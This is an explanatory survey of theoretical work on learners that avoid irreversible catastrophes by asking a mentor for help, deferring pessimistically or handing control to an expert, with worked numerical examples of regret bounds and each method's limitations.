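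The learner never observes a payoff, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers, and the mentor follows a fixed policy that may not be the best one. A guarantee relative to a reckless mentor is of little use, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no reliably safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better not to build the application.

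The goal is for both the learner's *total* regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help to approach zero as the length of the run, T, increases. Total regret can shrink even though a longer run offers more chances to fail, because the learner is given T in advance and can be more careful from the first step when T is larger.

### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, a learner cannot guarantee low regret while rarely asking its mentor for help. If the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor survives and the learner almost certainly does not.

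In the construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose this range has 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk, and a separate coin flip decides which. The risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, so it averages 1 in 40,000.

Over a million steps, a learner that asks 1,000 questions gets information on at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

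The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With 1,000 sections, the learner could ask about each one. With a million sections, even a learner that was wrong at every step would have at least a 60% chance of surviving, because each mistake would carry so little risk.

### Learning from similar situations

The positive result needs two assumptions. The first is *local generalization*: what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a, then for any two situations x and x′,

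|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (the distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. For example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3 mm spot that is otherwise similar. Without this assumption, a single wrong action could be fatal even in a familiar situation. The learner would then have to match the mentor every time, and Plaut and colleagues show that this can be impossible.

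Local generalization also holds in the example with 10,000 sections, so it is not enough by itself. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations in which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. Rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. In the impossibility proof, each section needs its own answer, so the dimension grows with the number of sections. If the class has a finite VC dimension, the guarantee also requires that situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated. This condition is unnecessary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

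The algorithm combines Hedge with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. Hedge keeps a weight for each policy in a finite list that approximates the class, and uses the weights to choose a policy, which proposes an action.
2. At randomly chosen steps, the learner asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently.
3. At every step, it looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took the proposed action. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it asks again and follows the answer.
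4. If it has not asked, it takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If L is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1, a wrong action lowers the chance of survival at that step by at most 0.001. The reductions from twenty mistakes add up to at most 0.02. A lower threshold reduces this harm but makes the learner ask more questions.

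If n numbers describe each situation, regret over T steps is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out logarithms and factors that do not depend on T. Both goals are achievable, since regret and the fraction of steps on which the learner asks fall toward zero as T grows. The decline is extremely slow when n is large, because the learner needs examples near every situation it might meet. Ignoring the omitted factors, the learner still asks on 10% of steps in a run of a million steps when n = 1, and reaching the same rate when n = 10 takes 10⁴² steps.

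### Earning reward as well as surviving

A learner can avoid catastrophe and still earn little reward, just as a parked car avoids crashes but takes nobody anywhere. Plaut and colleagues ended the 2024 paper by asking whether a learner could also earn a high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can, even when there are infinitely many states.

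Baseline regret compares separate runs of the learner and the mentor from the same starting state. If the learner enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, its regret keeps growing for the rest of the run. Local generalization also covers transitions, meaning that using the mentor's action from a similar state changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly.

The proof divides regret into *state-based* regret, the loss from being in a worse state than the mentor would have reached, and *action-based* regret, the loss from choosing a worse action than the mentor would in the learner's state. Suppose that at some step the mentor would earn 0.8 in its own run and 0.7 in the learner's state, while the learner earns 0.65. The state-based regret is then 0.1, and the action-based regret is 0.05.

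The survival guarantee limits both parts. Suppose each step of a 10,000-step run earns between 0 and 1, and the learner's mistakes change the course of the run with probability at most 0.01. The expected loss from ending up in worse states is then at most 100. This probability shrinks as the planned run gets longer, so the average loss per step approaches zero even though the total may grow. The same algorithm therefore earns nearly as much as the mentor.

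Total regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. This improves on the earlier rate for questions, but with n = 10, the share of steps that involve a question still takes about 10²² steps to fall to 10%, ignoring constants. Starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions.

Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a list of policies that takes a lot of computation to produce, and it must measure distances between states perfectly. In effect, it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The learner must also observe the full state and be given a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. Because it learns only to copy the mentor and ignores rewards, it has no mechanism for outperforming the mentor.

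### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's learner can do better than its mentor, whom she calls an advisor. When the learner delegates a step, the advisor acts and the learner observes the action and the next state. The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still achievable;
- it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

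Suppose a machine has three settings. One earns 0.5 per step, another earns 1, and the third destroys the machine. The advisor uses the first setting 90% of the time, the second 10% of the time and the third never. After about ten delegations on average, the learner sees the advisor use the second setting and knows that it is safe. The learner can then earn 1 per step by always using that setting. If it always delegated, it would average only 0.55, the same as the advisor, so a learner must eventually act on its own to achieve low regret relative to the best policy.

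The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which specifies how the environment behaves and how the advisor acts. It then works in intervals:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and finds the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under *every* remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise, it delegates.
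3. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a cut-off.

In Kosoy's world with two unknown actions, the learner needs to delegate to the advisor only once. If the advisor takes the first action, the learner can discard the hypothesis that this action leads to a trap, because the advisor never takes an action that does. In larger problems some risk remains, because the learner may discard the true hypothesis after misleading observations and then treat a fatal action as safe.

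The bounds use a discount factor γ, so about E = 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. Total regret relative to the *best* policy is of order E^(3/4), and the number of delegations is typically of order E^(1/4). For E = 10,000, these expressions equal 1,000 and 10, but the omitted factors are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that lose about 10 units of reward, the regret bound is informative only when E exceeds about 300 million, even if its unspecified constant is 1.

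The learner must know γ in advance, and there must be finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The calculations are manageable for a short list of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues object that a learner in a finite world could eventually ask about every state, but a real system never encounters exactly the same state twice.

### Preparing for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption of a finite world. Their agent considers a finite or countably infinite set of world-models, in which rewards and observations may depend on everything that has happened so far. Given the data, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

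For example, suppose the agent has to choose between a novel plan and a familiar one:

| World-model | Probability | Reward from novel plan | Reward from familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The novel plan has a higher average reward than the familiar plan, 0.79 compared with 0.48. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first three models and chooses the familiar plan, which earns at least 0.4 in all three. With β = 0.85, it keeps only the first two and chooses the novel plan.

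A pessimistic agent might never try anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. To decide when, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and computes the reward X that this mentor would earn in this world. It defers if X exceeds Y, the agent's own worst-case reward, by more than a random positive amount, or if Y is zero. If X = 0.7, Y = 0.4 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, it defers with probability 15%. If Y rises to 0.68, the probability falls to 1%.

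Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. These results do not establish how long this takes. They also compare the agent with a mentor starting from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap could satisfy them.

Protection against traps comes from a separate theorem. Take any event that has never happened, such as a reactor exceeding a certain temperature. One possible world-model matches the real world until this event and then gives zero reward forever. No data can contradict that model before the event happens. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model on its list and so assigns a worst-case reward of zero to any action that would cause the event. It therefore chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

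The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the ratio of the zero-reward model's initial probability to w. If w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, reducing this limit to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start can effectively increase w.

The designers do not need to list the events they fear, but the computer must be able to check for each one within limits on time and memory. The theorem applies equally to harmless events, so a very high β can also prevent useful innovations. If the mentor causes a catastrophe, the theorem offers no protection.

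The agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run, however high β is.

The guarantees for all these methods depend on what the mentor is like:

| | Mentor | What the learner needs | Guarantee | Computation |
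|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, survival | Fixed policy from a simple, known class | Distances between situations | Survival chance approaches the mentor's | Expensive list of policies |
| Plaut and colleagues, reward | Fixed policy from a simple, known class | Distances between states | Average reward approaches the mentor's | Expensive list of policies |
| Kosoy | Avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Limited regret to the best policy | Manageable for short lists |
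| Cohen and Hutter | Policy from a countable set; must itself avoid the feared event | A countable set of models that includes the truth | Eventually matches the mentor; rarely causes new events | Intractable except for very simple sets of models |

### Handing over before it is too late

A learner can also stop and let an expert finish the task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, May 2026) studies a learner that trains in one environment and then works in another where actions may have different effects. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions from the first environment, but only the states from the second. For example, dashcam videos from a new city show where drivers went but not how they steered.

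They define *stopped regret* as the learner's expected cost before it stops minus the expert's expected cost under the same stopping rule. *Switched regret* covers whole episodes. It is the expected cost when the learner acts first and the expert then takes over, minus the expected cost when the expert acts throughout.

Suppose a car skids towards a ditch just as the learner hands over control:

| | Cost before handover | Cost after handover | Total |
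|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, then expert | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Expert throughout | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Stopped regret is zero even though the expert takes over a car that is already out of control, while switched regret is 7. Low switched regret gives stronger protection than low stopped regret because it rules out frequent handovers in states from which even the expert cannot recover. But it does not always imply low stopped regret. If the learner's loss before handover is 2 instead of 1, but the expert's loss afterwards is 1 lower as a result, switched regret is zero and stopped regret is 1.

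The SeqRejectron algorithm looks for policies that agree with all the expert's recorded actions, then uses one to act and a small group of others as validators. If the policies are deterministic, the learner stops as soon as any validator would act differently. The algorithm uses recordings from the new environment to help choose validators that will detect a problem early enough. With a million possible policies and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 58,000 recordings from each environment to keep the stopping rate in the original environment below 7% and stopped regret below 29% of the largest possible cost.

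For randomised policies, the learner adds up the differences between its action probabilities and each validator's, and stops when any total exceeds a threshold. The proven bound on switched regret can shrink faster with more data than the bound on stopped regret. When the expert's actions cause little variation in cost and the number of recordings from the original environment is the limiting factor, halving the bound on switched regret takes 8 times as many of these recordings, while halving the bound on stopped regret takes 32 times as many. Goel and colleagues find this surprising because switched regret gives the stronger protection, and they leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

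The method was tested on a simulated lunar lander that trained without wind and then had to land in wind. Over 20 trials with 30 recordings from each environment, with a suitable threshold, the method rarely handed control to an expert in calm conditions and often did in wind. Handing over also led to a lower penalty than letting the learner land alone. The three validators were chosen with a heuristic, so the theorem does not cover this test. The method also needs an expert who has already worked in the new environment and can take over at any moment.
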